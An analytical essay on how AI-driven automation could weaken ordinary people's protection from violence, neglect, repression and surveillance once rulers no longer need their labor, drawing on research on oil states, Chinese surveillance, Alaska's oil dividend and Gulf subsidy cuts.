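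Employers can also get workers by making the alternatives worse. In *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages*, Dippel, Greif and Trefler study 14 sugar islands in the British West Indies from the end of slavery in 1838 until 1913. Planters lobbied for policies such as evicting and jailing small farmers who had settled on unused land, because people with no farm of their own had to accept plantation wages.

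When labor loses all its value, rulers no longer have this reason for violence. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, an employer uses guns only to make people work. If the work is worth less than the cost of getting it, the employer hires nobody and buys no guns. Rulers would have no reason to repeat the forced labor of the Congo, or to evict farmers just to make them work on plantations.

But the worker then gets only what they could get elsewhere, which in the model may not be enough to live on. The model also covers only force that employers use to make people work. A ruler who wanted the farms could use eviction notices just as effectively as the planters did.

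Coercion could also get worse before it ends. Suppose a worker's labor is worth 100 to an employer, and the worker could earn 80 elsewhere. Automation then reduces the value of that labor to 70, but eliminates so many other jobs that the worker could earn only 10 elsewhere. The gap has grown from 20 to 60, so the employer has more to gain from force. Workers in the last few jobs that machines cannot do might be in this position, unless they were scarce enough for employers to compete for them.

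Ending forced labor would save its victims from terrible treatment but would barely improve the average person's security. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite an estimate of at least 12.3 million forced laborers worldwide, or about 1 person in 550 at the time. Even if the true number is several times higher, the average gain in security would be small compared with the possible losses from eviction and neglect.

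### Violence in states that live on oil

Oil states offer more recent evidence about rulers who depend less on their people. DeMeritt and Young (2013), in *A political economy of human rights*, argue that repression costs a government less when it doesn't raise its revenue from its citizens. A government that jails or kills taxpayers loses their taxes but keeps its oil revenue. Their comparison of countries links oil to more violations of personal integrity rights, which protect people from killing, torture, disappearance and political imprisonment. This supports the idea that relying on citizens for revenue restrains government violence, but the finding can't be converted directly into a death rate, since a government can torture many more prisoners without killing a noticeable share of its population.

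Repression also seems to work better for governments with oil. *Curving the Resource Curse* (2020) cites two studies of this. Kirisci and Demirhan found that nonviolent campaigns fail more often as a state's oil revenue rises, and Girod and colleagues found that repression is more likely to make protesters give up in states with oil. Foreign customers may do little to protect people. In *A Chinese Resource Curse?* (2015), Bader and Daxecker argue that depending on oil exports to the United States harms human rights more than depending on exports to China.

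Governments may attack before any revolt begins. *Oil discoveries, civil war, and preventive state repression* (Carey, Bell and colleagues, 2022) starts from the idea that people who expect the state to become stronger have a reason to rebel now, while they still can. A government that expects this has a reason to repress them first. An automated army would also strengthen the state. The years just before it was ready could be more dangerous than the years after, because both the people and the government would know that the last chance to resist was passing.

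*Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) predicts that mass killing is most likely where natural resources bring in a lot of money, society is polarized, institutions limit how groups can divide that money, and labor is not very productive. The paper finds support for this in data on countries and ethnic groups.

Low productivity can make it profitable for rulers to kill or expel people. In a simple example, a country has 60 people in the ruling group and 40 outside it, and the law divides an annual oil income of 100 equally among them all. If the rulers kill or expel 20 of the others, their group's share rises from 60 to 75, but they lose the value of those 20 people's work. If each person's work was worth 1 a year to the rulers, they lose 20 to gain 15. If AI reduces the value of their work to zero, the rulers gain 15 and lose nothing.

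The rulers in this example gain money by killing people only because they would otherwise have to share it with them. So the money motive is strongest when rulers can remove people but cannot stop paying them. An equal dividend could create that incentive, since each extra person makes everyone else's payment smaller. A fixed payment to each person would have the same problem, because every death would save the state money.

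### A rough estimate

About fifty episodes of large-scale killing of civilians and mass displacement occurred between the Second World War and 2010. With roughly 150 countries over 65 years, that is about one episode per 200 countries each year, which gives a starting estimate of a 14 percent chance for an average country over 30 years. An individual's risk is well below 14 percent because most people in such a country are usually neither killed nor displaced.

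The share of people who die also varies. Few of the people moved in Sutherland died as a direct result, but perhaps a quarter of the Cherokees did. In Equatorial Guinea, where the rulers neglected their people but still needed some workers and soldiers, 109 of every 1,000 children were dying before their fifth birthday in 2010. People with no income, land or help would do far worse.

The table shows an excluded person's estimated risk of death over 30 years if rulers need nobody's labor. The chance of each event is a judgment informed by the cases above.

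| What happens | Secure rulers with plenty of land | Rival rulers short of land |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers take the person's land | 5% chance × 10% die = 0.5% | 30% chance × 15% die = 4.5% |
| Rulers attack the person's group as a threat | 5% chance × 2% die = 0.1% | 20% chance × 5% die = 1% |
| Rulers give nothing and nobody else helps | 10% chance × 25% die = 2.5% | 30% chance × 50% die = 15% |
| Any of these | about 3% | about 20% |

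For neglect, the 25 percent reflects the quarter of Americans who own nothing and might be unable to support themselves. It rises to 50 percent when land is short because more people would have lost their fields and homes. Neglect accounts for most of the deaths in both columns, and would still if the chance of losing land were twice as high, so a forecast that counted only massacres would miss most of the danger. Recording deaths from neglect as both a loss of security and zero consumption would count them twice.

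### What raises or lowers the risk

Scarce land raises the risk, but people need little of it. At thirteen people per hectare of wheat, feeding 8.2 billion people would take about 630 million hectares, or around 5 percent of the world's land outside Antarctica. If rulers lost 5 percent of output by leaving that land alone, an economy that doubled every year would make up the loss in about four weeks. But the loss would be permanent once the economy had used all the other land and stopped growing.

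The average also doesn't show which land rulers would want. Highland landlords had plenty of hillside, but sheep needed the low ground where people lived. Data centers and factories might similarly need river water, ports and power lines that are already close to towns. Rulers who could build in deserts or in space would have less reason to move anyone. A high market price for land is a useful warning sign, because it measures how much someone would gain by taking the land.

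Rivalry among rulers could make even 5 percent seem worth taking, since a ruler who left it alone might fall behind one who didn't. Herd argues in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* that several rivals with powerful AI would be much more dangerous than a single secure ruler, because they might take drastic action out of fear of one another. As noted earlier, Herd also argues that a secure ruler would not need to take anyone's land. That is a good reason to expect less violence over land in the first column of the table, but it doesn't help people whom such a ruler ignores.

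Evidence on how rivalry between states affects repression is mixed. Artabe, Chapa and colleagues (2023) argue in *External Threats, Capacity, and Repression* that the threat of war gives leaders political cover for repression but also reduces repression in other ways. Past rulers who feared invasion had one reason to treat people better, because they needed taxpayers and soldiers. Rulers who fought with machines would lose that reason but could still use the threat of war to excuse repression.

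Cheap automated force would make smaller gains worth taking. In the example of the district worth 290 a year to clear, a ruler would leave people where they were if removing them cost 400 a year in troops, but would remove them if it cost 5. The Sutherland estate had to worry about militiamen who sided with the tenants, and its agent had to answer for the removals in court. Machines would have no family ties to the people they removed. They could also remove people with fewer deaths, by surrounding a village in such numbers that nobody tried to resist. Cheaper force could therefore lower the share of displaced people who die during removal while greatly increasing the number who lose their homes. Whether they survived after that would depend on where the machines took them and whether anyone sent food.

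## Freedom under rulers who do not depend on their subjects

Qatar's citizens live very well, but they are not free to say what they like. In 2012 a Qatari court sentenced the poet Mohammed al-Ajami to life in prison over verses that criticized Arab rulers. An appeals court cut the sentence to 15 years, and the emir pardoned him in 2016.

Freedom needs its own estimate because growth doesn't remove a ruler's main reason for restricting it. A ruler whose income has grown a hundredfold would hardly notice the cost of a clinic. A free newspaper cost the ruler little even before that growth, but it might help someone else take power, and the ruler would still worry about that after getting richer.

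### Why rulers suppress what helps people organize

*Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008) starts from the winning coalition, the supporters a ruler must keep satisfied to stay in power. In a military dictatorship these might be a few dozen officers, and in a presidential democracy about half the voters. The ruler can reward them with private goods that only they get, such as cash and contracts, or with public goods that everyone gets, such as clean air and national defense.

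Whether a ruler gains more from paying supporters directly or from providing public goods depends on the size of the coalition. A ruler with $100 million to spend can give 100 supporters $1 million each. The same money would give 10 million supporters only $10 each, so the ruler would do better to spend it on public goods they can all use. People outside the coalition get only the public goods, so they do badly when the coalition is small. If AI lets a ruler replace officers and officials with machines, the coalition shrinks and more people end up outside it.

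Some public goods also help people organize. In *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith call these coordination goods, and include a free press, free assembly, open government and easy communication. People can't join a protest in the next town if they never hear about it or have no way to get there. News and roads can also help farmers find better prices for their crops.

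A ruler who fears a revolt can provide more public goods, so that fewer people want to revolt, or cut coordination goods, so that a revolt is less likely to succeed. Cutting coordination goods also makes people less productive, which reduces the revenue of a ruler who taxes their work but not of one funded by oil or foreign aid.

Suppose a government has revenue of 100 a year. Suppressing speech and assembly would reduce people's taxable earnings by 30 percent, but would also lower the ruler's yearly chance of losing power from 4 percent to 2 percent. If the ruler considers losing power as bad as losing ten years of revenue, or 1,000, the added safety is worth 2 percent of that, or 20 a year.

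| Share of revenue that comes from people's work | Revenue lost through suppression | Value of added safety | Ruler's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30 | 20 | Allow the freedoms |
| 67% | 20 | 20 | Either |
| 10% | 3 | 20 | Suppress them |
| 0% | 0 | 20 | Suppress them |

Suppression pays whenever

share of revenue from people's work × fraction of earnings lost < fall in yearly risk × years of revenue at stake

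If machines do nearly all the work, rulers lose almost no output by stopping people from sharing information freely, so even a small gain in safety is enough to justify suppression for them. The machine economy might still need some people, such as engineers, to share information freely, but the rulers could let engineers talk to one another without extending the right to everyone else.

In the full model, a ruler's response also depends on the size of the ruler's coalition of essential supporters. In one of Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's numerical examples, a ruler with fewer than 39 essential supporters provides so few coordination goods that nobody can organize. A ruler with more than 662 provides enough public goods that people don't want to revolt. Rulers in between face a threat of revolt, and they respond by cutting public goods if they have up to 494 supporters and by expanding them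 if they have more. In most of the simulations, income that required no labor widened the range of coalition sizes at which rulers were threatened and made them more likely to respond with cuts.

Cuts also make it easier for a ruler to purge supporters, since those who survive a purge have more to gain. In July 1979, six days after becoming president of Iraq, Saddam Hussein called leading officials to a meeting and read out the names of 68 supposed plotters. Guards led them out one by one, and the officials who remained cheered. People who help a ruler automate the army and the ministries may expect to belong to the ruling group, but they could be excluded from it once the work is done.

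### Testing the model on 108 countries

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested these predictions on 108 countries between 1972 and 1994. They measured coordination goods with an index of four things: a civil liberties score, the number of radios per person, the number of general strikes, and whether figures for the government's tax revenue were available. They then looked at how the index changed over five years, separately for countries where unrest had been growing and countries where it had been falling.

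Where unrest was growing and the coalition was as small as possible, extra oil exports or aid worth 10 percent of GDP were associated with a drop of about a fifth of a standard deviation in the index. A drop of that size would move a country from the middle of the ranking to roughly the 42nd percentile. In countries with the largest coalitions, extra oil or aid made no clear difference. These results fit the model, though the drop is modest.

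The results for countries where unrest was falling fit the model less well. The model predicts that oil should make no difference there, because the rulers have less to fear. But oil was still associated with fewer freedoms in the least democratic of these countries, and the estimate was no smaller than where unrest was growing. The combined effect of oil and aid was not statistically clear in the main version of the test. Perhaps these rulers had other reasons to suppress freedoms, or perhaps unrest was falling because they had already suppressed the opposition and intended to keep it suppressed.

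Bueno de Mesquita and Smith admit that the measure of threat is rough. General strikes are also a problem, because they count both as a sign of freedom and as part of the threat. But the results were similar when the civil liberties score replaced the whole index.

### Whether AI would replace the press

Rulers sometimes allow a freer press, as Gorbachev did, to expose officials who hide their failures. The economists Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin argued in 2009 that this motive is stronger in dictatorships with little oil. A ruler with little oil needs competent officials to keep the economy going, and a secret service is a poor substitute for the press because its agents may collude with the officials they are supposed to watch. A ruler with plenty of oil can tolerate bad officials and has more to lose if a free press helps people revolt.

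Their data support this. The media were less free in oil-rich countries, especially the less democratic ones, and the pattern held when they compared each country with itself over time.

According to *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), China's censors have generally not targeted news of local unrest, and some researchers think such reports are useful to Beijing because they reveal what local officials would rather hide. The censors seem to allow the reports for this reason.

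AI could give rulers much of this information without a free press. An AI system would not have family ties to officials, as a secret policeman might, but officials who knew what data it used could falsify them. If AI replaced the officials too, the ruler would mainly need to check on the AI, and a few trusted experts could do that more easily than a newspaper could.

A ruler who still needed information from ordinary people could get it without letting them communicate freely with one another. If an AI read every message sent to a private complaint line, the ruler could learn that two villages had broken water pumps without either village learning about the other's.

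Better information may also make rulers less generous. Xu (2020) argues that rulers who can't identify their opponents have to keep everyone content, while those who can will arrest their opponents instead. As Chinese counties introduced digital surveillance, they spent more on public security, arrested more activists, and provided fewer public goods. Anyone estimating transfers and freedom should therefore not treat the two as independent.

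### The dispute over oil and democracy

Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether oil also prevents people from choosing their rulers. Michael Ross, a political scientist, argued in 2001 that it does, partly because rulers with oil can keep taxes low and spend heavily on patronage. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this in 2011 with data going back to 1800. They compared each country with itself over time and found no sign that reliance on resources made countries less democratic. Of 53 resource-reliant countries, only eight seemed to become less democratic as their resource income rose.

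*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalyzed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without oil did so at more than twice the rate of those with oil. The difference was fivefold when only countries that produced at least $500 worth of oil per person were counted as oil producers.

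Haber and Menaldo missed the oil curse partly because they had no comparison group. After the 1970s, many oil states became somewhat more democratic, but countries without oil became much more so. Without that comparison, the oil states' gains look like evidence against a curse.

Andersen and Ross think nationalization caused the change. Before the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept less favorable terms. By one estimate, the governments' share of profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. The timing fits, but Andersen and Ross cannot prove that nationalization was the cause because reliable data on it are lacking.

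If they are right, it matters who receives the income from AI. A dictator who owned the data centers would resemble the oil rulers of the 1980s. If private companies kept the profits and paid little tax, the government would still need revenue from its people, although the companies might become powerful enough to join the ruling group.

The measured effect is not large. In one version of the analysis, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years. Dating the change in oil's effect to 1984 instead of 1980 increases the drop to 4.7 points. Andersen and Ross think both figures are too low because they average over all countries, while oil mainly keeps existing dictatorships in place. Masi and Ricciuti later found that established democracies stayed democratic after discovering oil, which is consistent with this view. But none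 of these countries could do without its people's work, so the effect of AI could be much larger.

### Face recognition and protest in China

The best evidence on how AI itself affects political freedom comes from China. Beraja and colleagues combined records of 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with a database of nearly three million government contracts. After unrest in a district, the local police tended to buy more facial recognition technology in the next quarter.

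It was harder to tell whether face recognition reduced unrest, because the police bought the most where they expected trouble. Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather, which nobody controls but which affects how likely unrest is. They checked whether weather that tends to bring unrest led to less of it in places where the police had already bought more face recognition than in places where they had bought less.

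Where the police had one standard deviation more AI, the weather's effect on unrest was about a quarter smaller. Where they had also bought more cameras to go with it, the effect was about half as large. A stormy month that would otherwise have brought 20 extra incidents would bring about 15 with the additional AI and about 10 with the additional cameras as well. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference, which suggests that the result doesn't merely reflect better-run local governments.

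Police departments that bought the technology also hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. When cameras replace patrol officers, there are fewer people who could refuse to break up a protest.

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, presented at a conference in August 2026, maps cameras in China using 8.2 million street-view images and compares the map with the locations of 136,330 protests. Cameras reduced protests only within about 200 meters, and may have pushed some of them a little further away. Cities with more cameras did not reliably have fewer protests, but cities with face recognition did, especially if they also had many cameras. This is probably because the police could identify organizers before a protest grew.

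But people in China still protest. In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) point out that recorded dissent has continued to rise even as surveillance has spread. In 2022, people across the country protested against pandemic lockdowns, and some openly criticized the national leadership. Many other protests are about unpaid wages, seized land or polluted water, and surveillance doesn't remove those grievances.

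These findings are compatible, because protests can increase nationally while surveillance keeps them lower than they would otherwise be. Most of the evidence concerns facial recognition, but newer AI can also read what people write. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) describes a Russian system, Oculus, that detects banned material online and monitors the people who share it.

Carrozza and colleagues think AI matters most for governments that are still becoming authoritarian. China spent decades building a network of neighborhood committees and local police stations before it added AI. Other governments can now buy much of the technology ready-made. In half-free countries, a government might therefore acquire the means to control people well before it could do without their labor.

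### Would a secure ruler bother to censor?

There is a good argument that a ruler whom nobody could overthrow would leave people alone. In the example above, suppression was worth 20 a year because it made the ruler safer, so it would be worth nothing to a ruler who was already completely safe. *How Modern Dictators Survive* (Guriev and Treisman, 2015) argues that modern dictators censor the media to persuade people that they are competent, because people who stop believing it will overthrow them. A ruler who could not be overthrown could let people freely criticize the government's mistakes.

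The argument works best for a single ruler with no rivals, little interest in what people think and no wish to change how they live. Such a ruler might tolerate newspapers, churches, clubs and even street protests. People would still have no say in how they were governed, because the ruler could ignore them.

Their freedom would also be fragile. If a minor official closed a newspaper out of spite, the editor could appeal only to a ruler who did not care. The ruler would probably be secure because machines were watching everyone, so people might have free speech but no private conversations. People who know that a machine records every remark may say less, even if nobody has been punished yet.

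A ruler would also have to become secure first. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith find that rulers with small coalitions are in the most danger when they have just taken power, because their supporters do not yet know who will be kept on. A new ruler would have strong reason to censor in those years. Nobody could later force the ruler to repeal the restrictions, and an indifferent ruler might never do so.

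Rival factions would weaken the argument considerably, because one faction might use a leaked document or a large crowd to discredit another even if the public could never win a revolt. Factions competing for power have sometimes given ordinary people more rights to win their support, but they would have less reason to do so if ordinary people had no votes, soldiers or money to offer.

Some rulers also want admiration. In Turkmenistan, whose economy depends largely on natural gas, Saparmurat Niyazov became president for life in 1999. He later renamed January after himself and added questions about a book he had written to the driving test. He did not need to do any of this to stay in power. A ruler who wanted sincere admiration might allow criticism, since praise means little when people have to give it. But a ruler who could read everyone's private messages would know who was insincere,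 and might punish them.

Rulers' moral and religious aims are probably the greatest danger to freedom because security does not weaken them. Iran's government has enforced a dress code for women for decades. In 2022 the death of Mahsa Amini, a young woman whom the morality police had arrested over her headscarf, set off some of the largest protests in the country's recent history. A government that cared only about its safety might have dropped the rule long before. Some Iranian leaders may have feared that a concession would look weak, but many evidently believe in the rule. If they faced no danger of revolt, they could enforce it more strictly.

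### Freedom to leave

Rulers have often stopped people from leaving because they needed their labor. Roughly three million people, many of them young and skilled, left East Germany before its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. Highland landlords supported restrictions on emigration while they needed kelp workers and, once they no longer needed them, paid people's fares to leave. Rulers who didn't need people's labor would lose this reason to keep them in, and might be glad to see them go.

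The harder problem for people trying to leave would be finding a country that would admit them. Today a country that admits a nurse or a builder gains a worker. If machines did that work, a newcomer would mostly be an expense. Suppose a country pays each resident $9,000 a year from its AI income. Admitting a million people would cost it $9 billion a year. Voters might accept some refugees out of kindness, but employers would no longer lobby to let more people in.

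People who depended on transfers from their government would probably lose them if they left the country, and they might still be under surveillance abroad. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* describes accounts, since banned by OpenAI, whose users had ChatGPT debug code for a social media monitoring tool. The users' promotional material described sending the results to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents who monitored protests abroad. A ruler who feared exiles might prefer to keep critics at home, where they are easier to control.

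Travel within a country could also become harder. A government that taxes wages loses money if workers cannot reach their jobs, but it loses no wage tax by confining people who have no jobs. In Xinjiang, in western China, the authorities already combine phone tracking, biometric data and AI risk scores to monitor Uyghurs, according to Carrozza and colleagues.

### Private life

Watching everyone used to take an enormous number of people. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and more than 170,000 informers in a country of 16 million. That was roughly one employee or informer for every 60 people, and they still could not read and listen to everything.

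AI could monitor what people say and write for very little money. Suppose a person speaks and writes 20,000 words a day, or 7.3 million a year, and an AI model can read a million words for 15 cents. Reading all of that person's words would cost about $1.10 a year. Doing this for 8.2 billion people would cost about $9 billion, less than 0.01 percent of today's world output. Collecting the words would cost more, although most people already carry a phone with a microphone. Even rulers with only a slight interest in people's private lives would find this worth paying for.

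Some surveillance makes daily life better. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an eye on the villain*, found that crime fell faster between 2014 and 2019 in Chinese cities with denser camera networks, especially crime in public view. To separate the cameras' effect from other differences between cities, they used the fact that cities with local camera manufacturers tended to install more cameras. People who were safer on the street might reasonably welcome the cameras, as long as the government used them only against crime.

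People also adjust to being watched. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance*, studied two surveillance projects in China that coincided with national surveys. People followed the rules more closely when the surveillance was new, but the effect faded as they got used to it and revised their estimates of the risk. This is mildly encouraging, but they may have relaxed because the authorities did not act on most of what the cameras recorded. If an AI system detected every violation and issued a penalty within seconds, people would have no reason to relax.

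### A rough estimate of freedom

The table gives the chance that an excluded person would have about as much of each freedom as people in a typical democracy have today. It assumes that the rulers need nobody's labor and that the transition is over. The numbers are guesses informed by the evidence above.

| Freedom | One secure ruler who wants little from people | Rival factions | Rulers with moral or religious aims, or a strong wish for admiration |
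|---|---|---|---|
| Saying and publishing what they like | 60% | 20% | 10% |
| Organizing without permission | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Leaving, with somewhere to go | 40% | 25% | 20% |
| Living without constant monitoring | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Removing their rulers | 1% | 1% | 1% |

If the three kinds of rule were equally likely, the chances would average 30 percent for speech, 17 percent for organizing, 28 percent for leaving, 7 percent for privacy and 1 percent for removing the rulers. If a single secure ruler were by far the most likely outcome, the figure for speech would be much higher, but the figure for privacy would be barely higher.

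The chances in each column are also linked. A ruler who lets people organize will almost certainly let them speak, so multiplying the percentages would greatly understate the chance of having several freedoms at once. The freedom to leave may deserve extra weight, because a person who can move to a freer country can regain the others there.

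## Whether promises of support would be kept

People who expect to lose their bargaining power could use it while employers still need workers and armies still need recruits. Voters and unions might win a legal right to part of what machines produce. The rulers who agreed to this might be sincere. But decades later, different rulers with automated armies would decide whether to keep paying, and nobody could punish them for stopping.

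### Promises made under a passing threat

An elite may promise a reform that would make everyone better off, but people have little reason to believe the promise if the elite will later gain by breaking it. Economists call this the commitment problem. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) described it when it gave Acemoglu, Robinson and Simon Johnson the Nobel prize in economics.

As noted earlier, the threat of revolt comes and goes in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. Suppose people normally get 30 of the 100 an economy produces, and a successful revolt would give them 60 a year for good. If the chance to revolt comes one year in ten, and the rulers pay only in those years, people would average just 37 a year even if the rulers handed over the whole 100 each time. They would do better to revolt while they can. For payments to match what a revolt would bring, the danger has to return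 in at least three years out of seven:

(4/7 × 30) + (3/7 × 100) = 60

Rulers who are seldom threatened have to offer something that lasts, such as the vote, which lets people set taxes even in years when they pose no threat. Well-organized people are, surprisingly, less likely to win the vote, because they can threaten rulers often enough to make promises of payment believable. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the nineteenth century, responded with a welfare state.

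AI could permanently end the threat of revolution. *Crisis without Collapse* estimates that a sharp fall in living standards makes revolution possible for roughly four to nine years, after which people have grown used to being poorer. If people won a guaranteed income during the last such period, they could not later enforce it by threatening revolution.

### What would make the vote last

Giving people the vote is a better guarantee than paying them only if rulers can't take the vote back. Acemoglu and Robinson assume in their model that rulers can't. They accept in a footnote that coups happen, but argue that excluding people becomes harder once they have voting rights and parties.

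In *Our Argument*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) distinguish the power that political institutions give people from the power that comes from being able to use force. An election gives people institutional power, but some ability to use force usually backs it up. A president who ignored a defeat would risk strikes, crowds in the streets and mutiny.

Black men in the American South won the vote after the Civil War, when federal troops could protect it. The troops stopped doing so in 1877, and Southern states later took the vote away. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896. A new state constitution then set tests that few of them could pass, and by 1904 only about 1,300 were registered. The Fifteenth Amendment, which bans racial limits on voting, remained in force throughout. White landowners still needed Black workers, but that need did not protect the vote once nobody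 would use force to defend it.

If strikes and revolts no longer worked, rivalry among the rulers might still protect elections. Evenly matched leaders may prefer an election to a fight, because the loser survives and can try again. But they could hold elections only among themselves. Before 1832, Britain had a working Parliament even though less than 10 percent of its adults could vote. Elections might also survive if whoever was ordered to cancel them refused. With an automated army, that would depend on whose orders the machines accepted.

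### Alaska's oil dividend

Alaskans could vote throughout the history of their oil dividend, but they still lost most of what the law promised them. In 1976 they amended the state constitution to put a quarter of certain state revenues, mainly from oil, into a permanent fund. From 1982 the state paid every resident an equal dividend each year. According to McGee (2020), in *Did the Alaska Supreme Court Get it Right in its Decision*, a formula in state law set the amount without further approval.

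In 2016 Alaska had a deficit of several billion dollars after oil prices fell, and lawmakers could not agree on how to close it, according to *Alaska Supreme Court upholds Walker's veto of PFD funds* (Bohrer, 2017). Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for dividends, and the legislature did not override the veto. Each resident got $1,022. Walker called the veto by far the hardest decision of his governorship and said it was necessary to ensure future dividends (Associated Press, 2017).

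Alaskans had relied on a guarantee of Permanent Fund dividends for 34 years when Governor Walker moved to shrink them in 2016. No court had ever ruled on whether a governor could do this, as the Anchorage Daily News' *Is it legal for Gov. Walker to shrink Permanent Fund dividends?* (2016) pointed out.

A state senator and two former legislators sued, and the case depended largely on the meaning of the word "provided." Alaska's constitution forbids setting revenue aside for a particular purpose, except as "provided" in the section that created the fund. In 2017 the state supreme court ruled that this exception covered the fund but not the dividend. McGee considers that reading unusual. Since the ruling, the legislature has had to approve the money for dividends every year, and the governor can veto it.

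Voters elected Mike Dunleavy governor in 2018 after he promised full dividends, but that did not reverse the cut, because the legislature kept paying less. In 2026 it set the dividend at $1,000, plus $200 for energy costs, for nearly 600,000 people, according to Newsroom America's *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). The formula for full dividends is still law, and Keithley, who campaigns against the cuts, estimates in *The Friday column* (2026) that it would have paid roughly $3,900.

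Alaska's Permanent Fund still held $91.9 billion by 2026 and had sent the state $3.8 billion, about two-thirds of the revenue that lawmakers were free to spend, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). Lawmakers spent most of that money on public services, which let them avoid cutting services or introducing an income tax. Poor families lose the largest share of their income from this choice. A family of four that gets $10,800 less than it was promised under the dividend formula loses 18 percent of an income of $60,000, but less than 4 percent of an income of $300,000.

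Alaska's constitution protected the fund but left the dividend payments to the officials in power at the time. The case is better evidence of how a promised payment competes with other government spending than of politicians keeping the money for themselves. Some voters probably preferred a smaller check to a new tax.

### Benefit cuts in the Gulf

The Gulf monarchies faced the same fall in oil prices, which began in 2014, but their citizens could not vote the rulers out. The International Monetary Fund projected a combined budget shortfall of $1 trillion if prices stayed low and governments changed nothing. *Refinancing the Rentier State* (Gengler, Shockley and Ewers, 2019) reports that most of the governments cut energy subsidies, which raised the price of fuel, water and electricity. They also agreed on a value-added tax, which applies to most things people buy. Saudi Arabia introduced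 it at 5 percent in 2018 and raised it to 15 percent in 2020.

The rulers preserved some support for citizens. Bahrain, which had put down a large uprising in 2011, delayed cuts to food subsidies to avoid adding to discontent. Saudi Arabia redirected cash benefits toward poorer citizens. Meanwhile, Gulf governments kept buying weapons and fighting a costly war in Yemen.

Gengler and colleagues surveyed 812 Qataris by telephone in early 2016 to find out which benefits citizens most wanted to keep. When asked about each benefit directly, people rated nearly all of them essential. So the researchers also asked them to imagine that the state had to cut spending, and to choose between two pairs of benefits, such as free electricity and a government job, or free health care and no taxes. Each person chose three times, from pairs drawn at random. The table shows how much each benefit changed the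 chance that people chose the pair containing it.

| Benefit | Change in the chance of being chosen, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Free education | +13 |
| Free health care | +9 |
| Free water and electricity | +8 |
| Government jobs | +4 |
| Land | 0 |
| Social allowance | −6 |
| No taxes | −9 |
| Marriage allowance | −18 |

A negative number means that people would rather keep other benefits, not that they disliked this one. Gengler and colleagues think Qataris prefer services that every citizen receives over benefits that depend on connections. A plot of land may be worth far more than free electricity, but getting one involves appealing to the royal court.

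In another experiment, on how the state should spend its money, participants again favored education and health most and involvement in foreign crises least. Citizens had no way to make their rulers follow these preferences.

Participants in these experiments could not refuse all cuts. In a 2017 survey of 788 Qataris, 30 percent chose a new tax on goods and services as the most acceptable way to close the deficit, and 23 percent chose lower allowances. Another 27 percent said without prompting that nothing on the list was acceptable. Among people aged 27 to 50, those with below-average incomes were more likely to reject every option.

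Qatar earned more than $175,000 per citizen from oil and gas exports in 2018, so these rankings may not hold in poorer places. But they suggest that a guarantee would be easier to defend if it provided schools and clinics that everyone used. Alaska's choice to protect services by cutting checks also supports this. In both places, though, cuts followed a fall in government income. Rulers of a fast-growing AI economy might never face that pressure to cut, unless an arms race created it.

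### Devices for guaranteeing a share

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes two heads of AI companies on how to share the gains from AI. Altman proposes taxing capital instead of labor and using the money to give citizens ownership and wealth. Amodei thinks a large basic income might be a small part of the solution. Neither statement gives anyone a legally enforceable right.

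Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare the main policies in a single economic model. They expect AI software to become plentiful once it can do all essential work, while chips and robots stay scarce. Nearly all income would then go to whoever owned the chips and robots, so a policy would have to reach that income to keep inequality down. Their comparison covers how well each policy would work if it stayed in force, but not how easily someone could cancel it.

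A basic income is the simplest form of support and probably the easiest to cancel, because a government can stop it with one budget vote. Even without a vote, a fixed payment shrinks relative to output as the economy grows. A payment of $10,000 is 11 percent of output per person when output is $90,000, but less than 0.1 percent once output has doubled seven times. Growiec and colleagues therefore suggest tying the payment to income from capital. They expect the owners of capital to lobby for slower increases.

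**Public shares.** The government could instead require large companies to give some stock to a public fund in which everyone has an equal stake. The fund's payments would grow with the companies. Growiec and colleagues say that people must not be able to sell their stakes, or ownership would soon become concentrated again. But owning shares doesn't guarantee control. If the public holds 20 of a company's 100 shares and the directors issue themselves another 100 for almost nothing, the public's stake falls from 20 percent to 10. As with Alaska's fund, politicians can also keep a government-run fund but spend its income on something else.

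**Taxes on AI use.** Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies count to bill customers. Cloud providers would check the count and report the tax due. Countries would collect the tax wherever people used the AI, so countries without AI companies would benefit too. But businesses could avoid the tax by running models on their own machines, and powerful countries could block it. The United States has already threatened tariffs against countries that taxed digital services. Irwin and colleagues think a group of countries acting together could resist that pressure, and they want governments to pass the tax before those governments lose their reasons to care about citizens.

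The proposed tax applies only to final consumers, so it would raise little in an economy where machines mostly sold to other machines. Growiec and colleagues also expect it to raise a shrinking share of income as software becomes plentiful, and think taxes on chips and robots would last longer. They discuss a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to auction permits to build chips and robots and pay the proceeds to citizens. Companies would find this harder to evade because they would have to pay before building anything.

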